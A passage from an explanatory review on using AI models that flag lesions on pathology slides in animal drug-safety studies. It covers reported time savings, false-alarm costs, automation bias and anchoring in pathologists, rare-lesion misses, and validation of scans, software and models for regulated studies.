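*Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies from 2019 to early 2024, mostly in radiology. Diagnosis took less time with AI in 44 of them and more time in one, while the other six measured only how much material was left to review. For prostate biopsies, the reported savings were 13.5%, 21.9%, 65.5% and more than 75%, a range too wide to predict the saving for rat tissue. The review's search also required the word "efficiency" or "workload", which probably favoured studies that reported a saving.

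The 65.5% came from a study that Jeong and colleagues classed as reducing the material a doctor must review. The 21.9% is more useful here because it came from a laboratory that was already fully digital, so switching from glass to a screen can't explain the gain. For *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (2023), Eloy, Marques and colleagues had four pathologists read 105 slides without AI and, after a break, read them again with it. Practice might explain part of the gain, since the reading with AI always came second.

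The largest recent study, Articulate Pro, followed routine prostate biopsies at three English hospitals (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*). It included 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them read with the commercial tool Paige Prostate. The study compared an early phase without AI with a later phase in which pathologists saw the tool's output during the read. Paige, the tool's maker, helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

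| Hospital | Change in average turnaround (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | −30.1 | −40.7 to −19.5 |
| B | +6.4 | −7.8 to +20.6 |
| C | −28.9 | −61.1 to +3.4 |

Only the change at hospital A was statistically significant. Turnaround here is the time from when the laboratory receives a case to when the pathologist gives final approval, so it includes waiting time. Cases averaged about nine slides. Even at five minutes a slide, a pathologist would need only about 45 minutes to read a case, so faster reading cannot account for a 30-hour reduction.

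Extra stains are a more likely explanation. Pathologists order them when they are unsure, then wait for the laboratory. With AI, the odds that a case needed an extra stain fell by half at hospital A and by more at the other two. In a UK breast biopsy trial described by the Royal College of Pathologists, the AI ordered the extra tests during a nine-month phase, so that the pathologist could assess everything in one pass. A routine safety study involves less of this waiting for AI to remove, because the pathologist reads most tissues with the standard stain alone.

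Hospital B's result is probably more relevant to drug companies. A second pathologist there routinely reports every case, and the staff time their work to a meeting about the patients' treatment. Browning and colleagues suggest this schedule is why turnaround did not fall. A drug company's turnaround could also stay the same if its pathologists read faster but the report still had to wait for peer review.

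At hospitals A and B, Articulate Pro also tested showing pathologists the AI's flags after they had read the slides without it. After seeing the AI's output and settling disagreements, they changed the diagnosis or cancer grade in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%), and five of these changes could have affected treatment. Hospital C stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory second opinions took too long. The study's rules created much of this work, so a simpler routine would take less time.

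Even the unaided read was not fully independent of the AI. One pathologist saw a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign, and considered ordering another stain, but held off knowing that the AI's result would follow. The AI marked the area as suspicious, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The study counted this as a change due to AI, although the pathologist had already seen the area and might have ordered the stain without the AI.

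In *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues (2026) tested the same order of reading on 199 stomach biopsy samples. Five pathologists classified each sample, then immediately classified it again with the marks visible. Sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0% and specificity fell from 94.7% to 94.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. The team didn't report reading times, but reading every sample twice can only add to the pathologists' work.

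*AI-powered case prioritization expedites review of malignant cases*, a poster from the company PathAI, describes a crossover study in which pathologists worked both with and without software that sorted their cases. They reached the cancers in their caseload sooner with the software. Sorting can do this without reducing total reading time. If 50 of 1,000 slides are abnormal, a pathologist reading in random order reaches the average abnormal slide about halfway through. With perfect sorting, all 50 come first, but the pathologist still has the other 950 to read.

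In a safety study, an early warning could let a company stop a harmful study sooner or start on the lower-dose slides. Sorting the whole study by score would scatter the control animals through the queue, but the pathologist needs to learn early on what their tissue looks like. Sorting whole organs instead, with the controls first within each organ, would avoid this.

### Where the saving comes from

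Flags during the first read can save time. Suppose a pathologist takes 60 seconds per slide without a model. With the model, the pathologist takes 80 seconds on a flagged slide, because of the marks to check, and 20 seconds on an unflagged one.

average time = share flagged × 80 + share not flagged × 20

- 20% flagged: 0.20 × 80 + 0.80 × 20 = 32 seconds
- 45% flagged: 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 20 = 47 seconds

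Reading 2,400 slides would take the pathologist 40 hours without the model, about 21 hours if the model flagged 20% of them and about 31 hours if it flagged 45%. If it flagged more than two thirds, the pathologist would be slower with the model than without it.

All of this saving comes from spending less time on unflagged slides. If 20 of 100 slides are flagged, those 20 take 400 seconds longer in total, and the other 80 take 3,200 seconds less. If the pathologist still spent 60 seconds on each unflagged slide, the average would be 64 seconds per slide, slightly longer than working unaided.

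A better display of the model's marks would save little time. Suppose it cut the reading time for a flagged slide from 60 seconds to 40. If 20% of slides were flagged and the pathologist still gave each of the others a full 60 seconds of attention, the average would be 56 seconds, a saving of only 7%. Most slides in a safety study are normal, so a large saving has to come from reading those faster, which gives the pathologist less chance of noticing a lesion that the model missed.

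The same assumptions give very different results for the four arrangements. When flags appear after an unaided read, the table includes an extra 20 seconds to check each flagged slide. The results for sorting are based on the assumption that the pathologist sees no marks.

| Arrangement | Average seconds a slide, 20% flagged | Average seconds a slide, 45% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 | 60 |
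| Flags during the first read | 32 | 47 |
| Flags after an unaided read | 64 | 69 |
| Sorted by suspicion, all read | 60 | 60 |
| Cleared slides not read | 16 | 36 |

Real pathologists may not behave this way. An experienced reader may already pass over an obviously normal slide in 20 seconds, which would leave little time to save. A cautious one may ignore the absence of flags and read at the usual pace. A time study should therefore report reading times for flagged and unflagged slides separately. The same drop in average time could mean that a pathologist is working more efficiently or has stopped looking closely at half the tissue.

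Counting cells is one task where a model could save time without shortening the pathologist's search for lesions. Deciphex and Charles River trained a model to find dividing and dying cells in rat livers, using 1,200 marked examples from 19 studies. Their abstract in the 2024 STP collection describes grading and counting these cells by hand as time-consuming, but doesn't report how much time, if any, the model saved. Once a pathologist decides that dividing cells matter in a study, software can count them across every liver while the pathologist reads something else.

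### What false alarms cost

In the example, a false alarm increases the time spent on a normal slide from 20 seconds to 80, adding a minute. If 5% of 2,400 slides are abnormal, 2,280 are normal. A model with a specificity of 85% would wrongly flag 342 of the normal slides, adding 5.7 hours of reading time. At 95%, it would wrongly flag 114 and add 1.9 hours.

The two flag rates in the example are realistic. PathAI and Merck's liver model would flag about 18% of slides if 5% were abnormal and the model were as accurate as it was on independent slides. Slootweg's kidney model flagged 45% of its test slides, most of them normal. A laboratory using the kidney model would save less reading time and, because the model's sensitivity is low, miss more lesions.

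False alarms can also cluster in one study, as they did when an artefact raised the scores of Merck's heart detector at one laboratory. If a similar artefact made a model flag all 80 hearts in a study, the pathologist in the example would need 107 minutes to read them, compared with 80 minutes unaided. The pathologist could not predict this from the average flag rate in earlier studies.

Taniyama and colleagues let pathologists switch between a broad set of marks and a narrow one to ease the trade-off between false alarms and misses. At low magnification, the broad set had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80%, while the narrow set had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 100%. A pathologist could search with the broad marks and confirm with the narrow ones, though this would take some extra clicking.

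### Scanning and report writing

A model can't flag a slide until the laboratory has scanned it and the software has analysed it. Rajpoot and colleagues list scanning capacity among the bottlenecks in study reporting. A laboratory that already reads on screens has accepted the scanning delay, but one that scans only to use a model should subtract that delay and the technicians' time from any gain. Analysing 2,400 slides would take one processor five days at three minutes a slide, the speed of the faster version of Graf's mouse liver model. A laboratory can shorten this by using more processors or by analysing slides as they come off the scanner.

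Pathologists also spend much of their time away from the slides. Rajpoot and colleagues describe an industry meeting where participants complained about searching separate systems for blood results, organ weights and old reports. The paper proposes a group of AI agents, programs that each handle one part of the job. One would collect the study's data, another would look for dose-related differences, a third would search earlier studies and published papers, and a fourth would draft the report. A fifth would check the draft for inconsistencies before the pathologist corrected and approved it.

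The participants saw the methods section as an easy place to start, because much of it is specimen lists and animal counts that people sometimes copy wrongly. They favoured trying the agents first in non-GLP studies. Histofy, which hosted the meeting, presented a report-drafting system at the 2026 STP symposium. The paper contains no timings, and the pathologist would still need time to check a draft against the data. But unlike flags during the first read, faster drafting could save time without reducing the time spent looking at tissue.

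## How flags change what a pathologist sees

Flags save time mainly because pathologists spend less time on unflagged tissue, but any lesion the model missed will be in that tissue. Flags can also affect the diagnosis of flagged tissue, because a pathologist who sees a coloured patch labelled "necrosis" may judge the cells differently than they would without the label.

### Five kinds of error

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. One form is accepting an incorrect flag. For example, a model might flag necrosis in the dense, glycogen-poor liver of a rat that has stopped eating, and a pathologist who would otherwise have called the liver normal might then record necrosis.

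The other form is neglecting unflagged tissue. If a high-dose rat has a few swollen cells in its adrenal gland and the model flags nothing, the pathologist may glance at the slide and move on.

Satisfaction of search means stopping after finding one lesion. A flag might lead the pathologist to chronic progressive nephropathy, the common background disease of the rat kidney. The pathologist might then record it and go to the next slide without noticing that the drug has killed a few tubule cells elsewhere in the same kidney. Pathologists make this mistake without a model too, but with flags, the first lesion they find is likely to be one the model recognises.

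Anchoring means staying too close to the first label or grade you see. If a model labels the pale spaces in a liver "fatty change, minimal", a pathologist who would have graded the change as moderate may settle on mild, and may not consider that the spaces could be glycogen.

Finally, people are more likely to miss something when it is rare. A pathologist who has just read 39 normal pituitary glands may miss a small lesion in the fortieth that they would have found if half the glands had lesions. This happens without a model too, but flags can make it worse.

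No published experiment appears to have tested how toxicologic pathologists respond to deliberately wrong flags on slides from a safety study. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of veterinary pathology and from the diagnosis of human patients.

### Experts shown deliberately wrong marks

Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, asked ten pathology experts to mark dividing cells in skin tumours from dogs. Such cells are scarce and easy to confuse with dying ones. The experts first worked without help. Two weeks later, they corrected marks that they believed a computer had generated. The team had secretly deleted the marks from 20% of the real dividing cells and added the same number of false marks to other cells. A neural network's scores determined which cells counted as easy or hard.

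| Difficulty | Deleted cells found, no marks shown | Deleted cells found, other marks shown | Wrong cells marked, no marks shown | False marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 41% | 14% | 71% |
| Medium | 43% | 26% | 17% | 77% |
| Hard | 26% | 18% | 26% | 84% |

The experts were worse at finding a dividing cell whose mark had been deleted when other cells were marked than when none were. Across the three groups, they found an average of 45% of these cells unaided and 28% when correcting the marks. False marks had an even larger effect. Unaided, the experts mistook about 19% of the falsely marked cells for dividing ones, but when correcting the marks, they left 77% of the false marks in place.

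The time per image fell from 338 seconds to 111, so the experts may have looked less carefully. False marks also stayed in place unless an expert made the effort to remove them. A toxicologic pathologist who has to enter each finding in the study record might accept fewer false flags. The experiment also can't distinguish neglect of unmarked tissue from satisfaction of search, because the team deleted only a fifth of the correct marks and the experts could see the rest.

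The team ran the same kind of test on cells from horses' lungs. In an easy task, with cell types that look clearly different, the experts found 84% of the deleted cells unaided and 78% when correcting marks. In a harder task, grading the iron pigment in cells after bleeding in the lung, they found 28% unaided and 10% when correcting marks. An early lesion in a safety study may also be hard to tell from normal tissue, so the loss there could be closer to that in the harder task.

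Pathologists can reject false flags when the flags don't determine the diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* (Abu-Dayeh, Cazzato and Giubellino, 2026) describes an experiment by Sturm and colleagues in which eight pathologists read 99 slides of moles and melanomas with and without a tool that flagged dividing cells. The tool wrongly flagged many pigmented cells, yet the pathologists agreed with the expert diagnosis about 90% of the time in both readings. False flags can even be useful. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (2024) reports that pathologists in a study by Tolkach treated them as warnings about areas that needed a closer look or another stain. The same review cites a small study by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust an AI whether or not it was accurate.

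Counts of missed cells don't show whether the experts looked at an unmarked cell and dismissed it, or never looked at it. Eye-tracking could distinguish the two, but no published study appears to have tracked pathologists' eyes as they read slides with a model's flags. In a pilot study without AI, *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise* (2014), seven pathologists read breast biopsies. The less expert ones looked more often at areas that were visually striking but irrelevant to the diagnosis, and went back to them more often. A bright overlay could draw attention in the same way. However, returning to the distracting areas in the study did little to predict which diagnoses the pathologists got wrong.

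### Anchoring on a number or a name

Severity grades depend partly on estimates of how much tissue is affected. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested a similar judgement in human pathology. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images, this time with a real model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images. In each round, the experts read half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

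The team fitted an equation to the 560 aided estimates:

aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's earlier estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate

For the same earlier estimate, an expert's final figure was 4.4 points higher on average when the model's figure was 10 points higher. Giving a second opinion this much weight can be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces the error. The average error fell with the model, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the experts also moved towards the model's figure, though by less, when it was further from the truth than their own.

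The team counted clear mistakes using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert moved from the correct side of the cut-off to the wrong side, where the model's estimate was. In 29, the model helped an expert correct an earlier mistake. The experts' average error fell even though more of these 67 estimates crossed the cut-off in the wrong direction than in the right one. The same could happen with severity grades, where a small shift in the estimated area can turn "minimal" into "normal".

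The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the model was right, so the rate was higher among images where the model was wrong. But some of the 38 experts' changes may have had nothing to do with the model. People often give different answers when they repeat an estimate, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often that happened.

Participants made 19 of these mistakes with the ten-second countdown and 19 without it. But the mistakes were larger under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4, and the weight participants gave the model's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the model less. The countdown only crudely imitates a reporting deadline, but the result gives some reason to worry about flags in studies where earlier delays have shortened the time for reading.

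Names can anchor a pathologist too. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020) reports how pathologists classified human liver cancers with a model's suggestion:

| Cases | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Hardest | 76% | 95% | 31% |

The drop to 31% probably overstates the harm, because the unaided figure covers all the hardest cases, while the 31% covers only those the model got wrong, which may have been harder for people too. But the drop from 92% to 65% on easier cases is also large, and the pathologists included specialists in liver disease.

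Neither of these experiments first gave the pathologists a long run of correct suggestions, as a good model would in daily use. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues came closer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 had wrong ones. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves and presented them as the output of a new AI product. A safety pathologist could see hundreds of correct flags before the first serious error, so their trust in the model could be at least as strong as the radiologists' was.

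### Why rare lesions are easy to miss

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people may learn to expect nothing and stop searching sooner. They may also demand more evidence before they report something unusual.

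Even expert cytologists who screen cervical samples miss more abnormal cells when such cells are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports the same effect in mammography. Radiologists missed cancers in what seemed to be their normal work, where 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers in a test where half the cases did. The effect may depend on how hard the task is. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

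In a rat study, background lesions may be common while a particular drug lesion appears in only three or four animals. Flags also make lesions rarer among the slides that a pathologist is most tempted to rush. In the earlier example, 5% of the 1,000 slides had lesions, but only five of the 860 slides that the model cleared did (0.6%). A pathologist who learns that cleared slides are almost always normal has a good reason to read them quickly, and is then more likely to miss the five with lesions.

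### How many lesions an aided pathologist misses

The total depends on both the model's misses and the pathologist's. If m is the share of lesions that the model fails to flag:

aided miss rate = (1 − m) × miss rate on flagged lesions + m × miss rate on unflagged lesions

Suppose the model misses 10% of lesions, the pathologist wrongly dismisses 1% of the lesions it flags, and the same pathologist would miss 5% of all lesions when working alone.

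| Share of unflagged lesions missed | Calculation | Aided miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as without a model | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% | 1.4% |
| 41% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% | 5.0% |
| 100%, because nobody reads unflagged tissue | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% | 10.9% |

The pathologist can therefore become eight times as likely to miss an unflagged lesion before the model stops being useful on this measure. The break-even point is much lower for a weaker model. It falls from 41% to 19% if the model misses 22% of lesions, which is the share of abnormal slides that PathAI and Merck's liver model missed in independent testing. It falls to 12% if the model misses 38%, the miss rate of Slootweg's kidney model.

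The first row of the table is optimistic, because the lesions a model misses are often faint or unusual, and a pathologist may miss more than 5% of them even with full attention. If the pathologist missed 20% of them, the aided miss rate would be 2.9%.

The larynx biopsy experiment in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* provides real figures for the formula. Eight pathologists each read 39 slides of invasive cancer with the model's prediction visible, giving 312 readings. The model had misclassified six of the slides as something less serious.

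- On those six slides, the pathologists missed the cancer in 19 of 48 readings (40%).
- On the other 33 slides, they missed it in 16 of 264 readings (6%).
- Overall, they missed it in 35 of 312 readings (11%), compared with 17% without the model.

The model's mistakes clearly caused only five of the 19 misses. In those five, the pathologist had diagnosed the cancer correctly unaided but missed it when shown the model's wrong prediction. In the other 14, the same pathologist had also missed the cancer without the model. Overall, the pathologists still missed fewer cancers with the model than without it.

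A common reply to worries about automation bias is that unaided readers also tire and miss lesions. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026) supports this reply. It compared a prostate cancer model with the majority diagnosis of 11 unaided pathologists. The majority missed two of 109 cancerous slides and the model missed none, although it flagged three of 41 benign slides. So a fair test of flags has to compare aided pathologists with unaided ones.

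A capsule endoscopy study suggests that ignoring unflagged material can do little harm if the model misses almost nothing. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a tiny camera and a doctor searches a long series of mostly normal images, somewhat like a pathologist reading a safety study. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) reports that doctors missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI (1.2%) and 211 without it (13.6%). With AI, they found no lesion that the model hadn't flagged. They may have relied entirely on the flags, but the model missed so few of the known lesions that this hardly affected the total. If the model had missed 22% of lesions, doctors who found only what it flagged would have missed at least 22% too.

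Average miss rates also hide an important difference for safety studies. A tired pathologist tends to miss a lesion in one rat and find it in the next, while a model that has never learned to recognise a lesion may miss it in every rat. Suppose the model's 10% miss rate comes from complete failure on one type of lesion in ten, and a drug causes a lesion in four rats. If the pathologist misses 41% of unflagged lesions, the average miss rate is 5% both with and without the model. But the chance of missing the lesion in all four rats is very different:

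- Without the model: 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million
- With the model: 0.1 × 0.41⁴, or about 3 in 1,000

The calculation assumes that the pathologist's errors in different rats are independent. But a pathologist who doesn't recognise a faint lesion in one rat will also miss it in others, so the true gap is smaller. Still, flags could reduce the number of missed lesions while making a study more likely to miss a drug effect altogether.

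### Working without the model afterwards

A pathologist may also carry a model's mistakes over into later work. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) tested this with volunteers, who learned to classify artificial "tissue samples" by the proportion of dark and light cells. One group saw advice from a fictitious AI that was correct on 50 of 60 samples and always wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells. This group kept making the AI's mistake after the advice stopped. The volunteers had only just learned the task and lacked a pathologist's years of training. A pathologist who works for months with a model that never flags minimal single-cell necrosis might gradually begin to treat it as normal.

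Deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill through lack of practice, is a separate risk. Toxicologic pathologists learn how much healthy tissue varies by reading thousands of normal slides. A trainee who only glances at slides the model has cleared gets less of that practice and would be less able to notice when the model is wrong. None of the pathology experiments above followed people through months of aided work and then tested them without the model. A laboratory could check for deskilling by testing its pathologists on a fixed set of difficult slides, without flags, before it adopts a model and again each year.

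### Reading before the flags appear

If the pathologist records a diagnosis before seeing any flags, the flags can't influence the first search. Kunar tested this order with students trained to find cancers in mammograms. Each condition had 1,000 images, 100 of them with a cancer. Of those 100, the computer marked the cancer correctly on 60, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. The students missed fewer cancers when they always searched first and saw the marks afterwards than when the marks were visible from the start. The difference was clearest on images where the mark was in the wrong place, and false alarms did not increase.

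In a separate experiment, students could choose to see the marks after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks were always visible, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. A laboratory that relies on flags as a second check would therefore need to show them on every slide.

The students were not radiologists, and the researchers had made all the cancers by pasting copies of four originals into normal mammograms. Taniyama's pathologists read stomach biopsies in the same order, and their accuracy did not change significantly once they saw the marks. They were already finding 92% of the abnormal samples unaided, which left little room to improve.

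People may also search less thoroughly if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers covered less of the image on their first look when computer marks would follow than when they had no marks at all. One pathologist in Browning's prostate study delayed ordering a stain because the AI's result was coming. If the first look becomes careless, reading unaided first loses much of its benefit and still takes longer than an unaided read alone.

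Reading first also offers little protection if the pathologist and the model make the same mistake. In another analysis of the tumour-cell experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked at estimates that were wrong both before and after the experts saw the model's figure. The model's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate if it was also wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the expert's earlier estimate, and 0.43 if it was more than 15 points away. The difference may be partly a statistical artefact, because it is hard to separate the influence of two numbers that are nearly the same. Whatever the exact weights, if a pathologist calls a faint lesion normal and the model then shows no flag, nothing prompts the pathologist to look again.

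### Showing how sure the model is

A model can display a confidence score beside its prediction so that pathologists know when to be sceptical. The larynx software showed a percentage and a label of "high" or "low". All six cancers that the model misclassified had a low score, but the less experienced pathologists still followed some of the wrong predictions and called invasive cancers normal or only slightly abnormal. The specialists made less serious errors on the same slides. One rejected the model's suggestion of a low-grade change and chose a high-grade one, which was still wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis.

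The researchers explained the software in a video tutorial and a written guide, and concluded that less experienced pathologists needed more than that. They suggested a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but did not test one. Frequent alerts would take time and could become easy to ignore.

A confidence score is also least useful for the lesions that matter most in drug safety. The larynx cancers belonged to a class that the model had learned, but a new drug lesion may not belong to any learned class. Graf's comparison of methods showed that a network can label unfamiliar tissue as healthy with a very high confidence score, in which case the slide would have no flag or warning.

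### Planted slides and peer review

A laboratory can directly measure neglect of unflagged lesions by mixing in test slides that have a known lesion but no flag. The pathologist would know that such slides exist but not which ones they are. Twenty test slides would be enough to detect serious neglect, because a pathologist who misses 5% of unflagged lesions would miss about one, while a pathologist who misses 41% would miss about eight. Measuring a low miss rate precisely takes many more. If a pathologist missed the lesion on three of 60 test slides, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

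Planted slides might also make pathologists more careful, because lesions would no longer be so rare. Adding 40 abnormal slides to the 860 cleared ones in the earlier example would raise the share with a lesion from 0.6% to 5%. The mammography results suggest that this could help, but they come from comparing 1% with 50%, a much larger change. Planted slides also have to look like the study's own. If they come from another laboratory and have a slightly different stain, the pathologist may recognise them and read only those with care.

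Viewing records could supplement the test slides. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* (2026) describes HistoCAM, a system that records which parts of a glass slide a pathologist views, at what magnification and for how long. Software for viewing whole-slide images could record the same information. A pathologist who spent three seconds on an unflagged liver at low magnification could hardly have searched it for single dead cells, but a longer viewing time doesn't prove that the pathologist was paying attention.

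Peer review offers another check if the reviewer reads without flags. Kunar cites earlier experiments in which two people searching the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one. If the first pathologist misses 41% of unflagged lesions and a reviewer using the same flags misses the same share, together they will miss about 17% of those on the slides they both read. If the reviewer works without flags and misses 5%, together they will miss about 2%. These figures assume that the two pathologists' errors are independent. No published study appears to have tested flag-free peer review in animal safety work.

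The reviewer would also have to see slides from the affected animals, which a small random sample can easily leave out, as in the earlier adrenal example. A laboratory that uses flags could draw more of the sample from unflagged tissue in high-dose animals, where a missed drug effect is most likely.

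## What must be shown before a model is used in a regulated study

A company that wants pathologists to use a model's flags in a GLP study has to show that the scans are as good as the glass slides, that the software works as specified, and that the model finds lesions in studies it has never processed. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can miss many lesions in a new study even when the scans are sharp and the software is reliable. The claims are easy to confuse because one company may supply both the slide viewer and the model, as Deciphex does.

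### Comparing scans with glass slides

Slide scanners typically find the best focus at a limited number of points and estimate it everywhere else, according to the FDA's *Use of Whole Slide Imaging in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2023). Tissue between those points can be blurred in the scan, and a pathologist cannot refocus a flat image as they could a microscope.

A laboratory can have the same pathologists read the same slides on a screen and under a microscope, then test for non-inferiority, meaning that the screen is at most slightly worse than the microscope. The laboratory first sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The screen passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin.

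Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and pathologists read 200 slides that each contain one known lesion:

| | Found on screen | Missed on screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on glass | 183 | 7 | 190 |
| Missed on glass | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

loss = (7 − 3) ÷ 200 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √[7 + 3 − (7 − 3)² ÷ 200] ÷ 200 = 1.6 percentage points

The confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points, so the screen narrowly fails. An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference between the two methods, which a careless laboratory could report as proof that they are equally good. With 400 slides and results in the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.2 to 4.2 points and the screen would pass.

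A system can pass the test overall and still be weak for one type of lesion. In the larger test, pathologists would find 14 lesions on glass that they missed on screen. If all 14 were single-cell necrosis, which can be the first sign of damage, reading on screen would be acceptable on average but poor for detecting that lesion.

In 2021, the review *Validation of digital microscopy* found few published validation studies for toxicology and some uncertainty about the minimum that GLP requires. Charles River's *Regulatory Acceptance of Digital Pathology for Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* summarises a larger 2026 validation of Deciphex's Patholytix platform by Zuraw and colleagues at several sites. Two board-certified veterinary pathologists examined scans of slides from six species, with several kinds of stain, at two separate times. They had to identify hard-to-see features, including dividing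 cells, single-cell necrosis, degenerating nerve fibres, bacteria and tiny blue-purple granules inside cells. Zuraw's team chose the features from a survey of more than 150 pathologists and checked them against the proceedings of a European expert workshop.

Charles River presents non-inferiority testing as the basis for accepting scans, but its account gives no margin, number of slides or detection rate. It describes something closer to a checklist of features that the pathologists had to recognise. The checklist is good evidence that the scans contain the necessary detail, but weaker evidence that someone reading thousands of scans would notice a few dead cells as often as on glass, because a pathologist with a list of features has some idea of what to look for.

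Charles River also reports that more than 600 GLP studies have been read on whole-slide images since May 2023, and says that regulators accept submissions based on them. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells such studies, but it could hardly have built that record if regulators objected to scans. The record is not evidence about models, because Charles River doesn't report how many of the studies used a model's flags.

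### Testing the software

Software validation checks a system against a written list of requirements. The Digital Pathology Association's *Validation of Digital Pathology in the Non-Clinical Environment* (2011) includes a sample table for matching requirements to tests and a sample form for test scripts, the step-by-step instructions that testers follow. For example, if one requirement is that nobody can alter the original scan, the script includes steps for trying to alter it.

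Each part of the system needs such tests. *Utilizing Whole Slide Images for the Primary Evaluation and Peer Review* (Jacobsen, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes a rodent inhalation study for which the contract laboratory validated the scanner, its software, the image database and a cloud platform. When the French medicines regulator commented on Zuraw's validation, it wanted test scripts to confirm that scans and their labels could not change. It also wanted the laboratory's management to verify independently that the data in the cloud were intact.

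Zuraw's team also scored each hazard by its severity, its probability and the chance of detecting it. The controls for one hazard, out-of-focus tissue on the scan, were automated and visual inspection at scanning, a further check by the pathologist, and rules for redoing a bad scan.

If the software fails to analyse a slide, the pathologist may see no marks and assume that the model found no lesions. To test how the software handles such a failure, a tester could load a damaged file and check that an error appears. Testers can also check that the same scan always gets the same score, that the software displays marks at the correct coordinates and that the intended version is running. These tests don't measure whether the model can detect lesions.

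### What changes from one study to the next

Accuracy in a new study depends on how closely its slides resemble the training slides. Many ordinary differences can cause errors:

| Difference | Effect on the image | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Colour and sharpness change | The model misses small lesions that look blurred |
| Stain | Tissue looks darker or pinker | Healthy cells resemble dying ones |
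| Section thickness | Thick slices hold more stain and nuclei overlap | Crowded normal cells resemble inflammation |
| Strain or age | Background lesions differ | The model flags common lesions of old rats |
| Species | Normal anatomy differs | Normal bands of tissue in a pig's liver resemble scarring in a rat's |
| Laboratory | Several of the above change together | Scores shift across the whole study |

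Sensitivity fell from 94% to 78% in PathAI and Merck's liver model. Such a loss of accuracy is hard to trace to one cause because several things usually change at once.

Developers try to prepare for these differences by training on varied slides. For its liver and kidney model, PathAI also trained versions on different parts of its data and combined them, partly to handle variation in tissue preparation, staining and imaging. Combining models can make better use of the variation already in a collection, but it can't add examples from a scanner or animal strain that the collection lacks.

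A model can also lose tissue before analysing it. To save time, software first separates tissue from bare glass, often by discarding areas with little colour, which can include fat and the air spaces of the lung. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) examines how this affects a detector that learns normal human tissue and flags artefacts such as folds and air bubbles. The usual colour-based method had left much of the fat and lung tissue out of the training set, so the detector treated that tissue as abnormal. With a method that kept it, the share of clean tissue wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 1.6%. Training on a random selection of this tissue, cut down to the original amount, worked just as well, so the gain did not come from having more training tissue.

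The 10.2% and 1.6% figures come from only four clean slides, and the benefit was much smaller with another type of detector. On 55 clean images from a separate collection, false marks fell by about a fifth, which could be due to chance. Differences in stain did not explain why the detector did worse on that collection, so correcting the colours of a new laboratory's slides may not be enough to restore a model's accuracy.

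In a safety study, tissue detection could also cause a lesion to be missed. If the software mistakes a pale area of lung for glass and discards it, the model never scores a small cluster of inflammatory cells there, and the pathologist sees no mark. A laboratory can check for this by displaying the discarded areas, especially in lung, fat and mammary gland.

### Why the test slides must come from new studies

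Slides from one study look alike for reasons unrelated to disease, such as the batch of stain. If a developer divides slides at random between training and testing, a model can score well by relying on these similarities, a problem researchers call data leakage.

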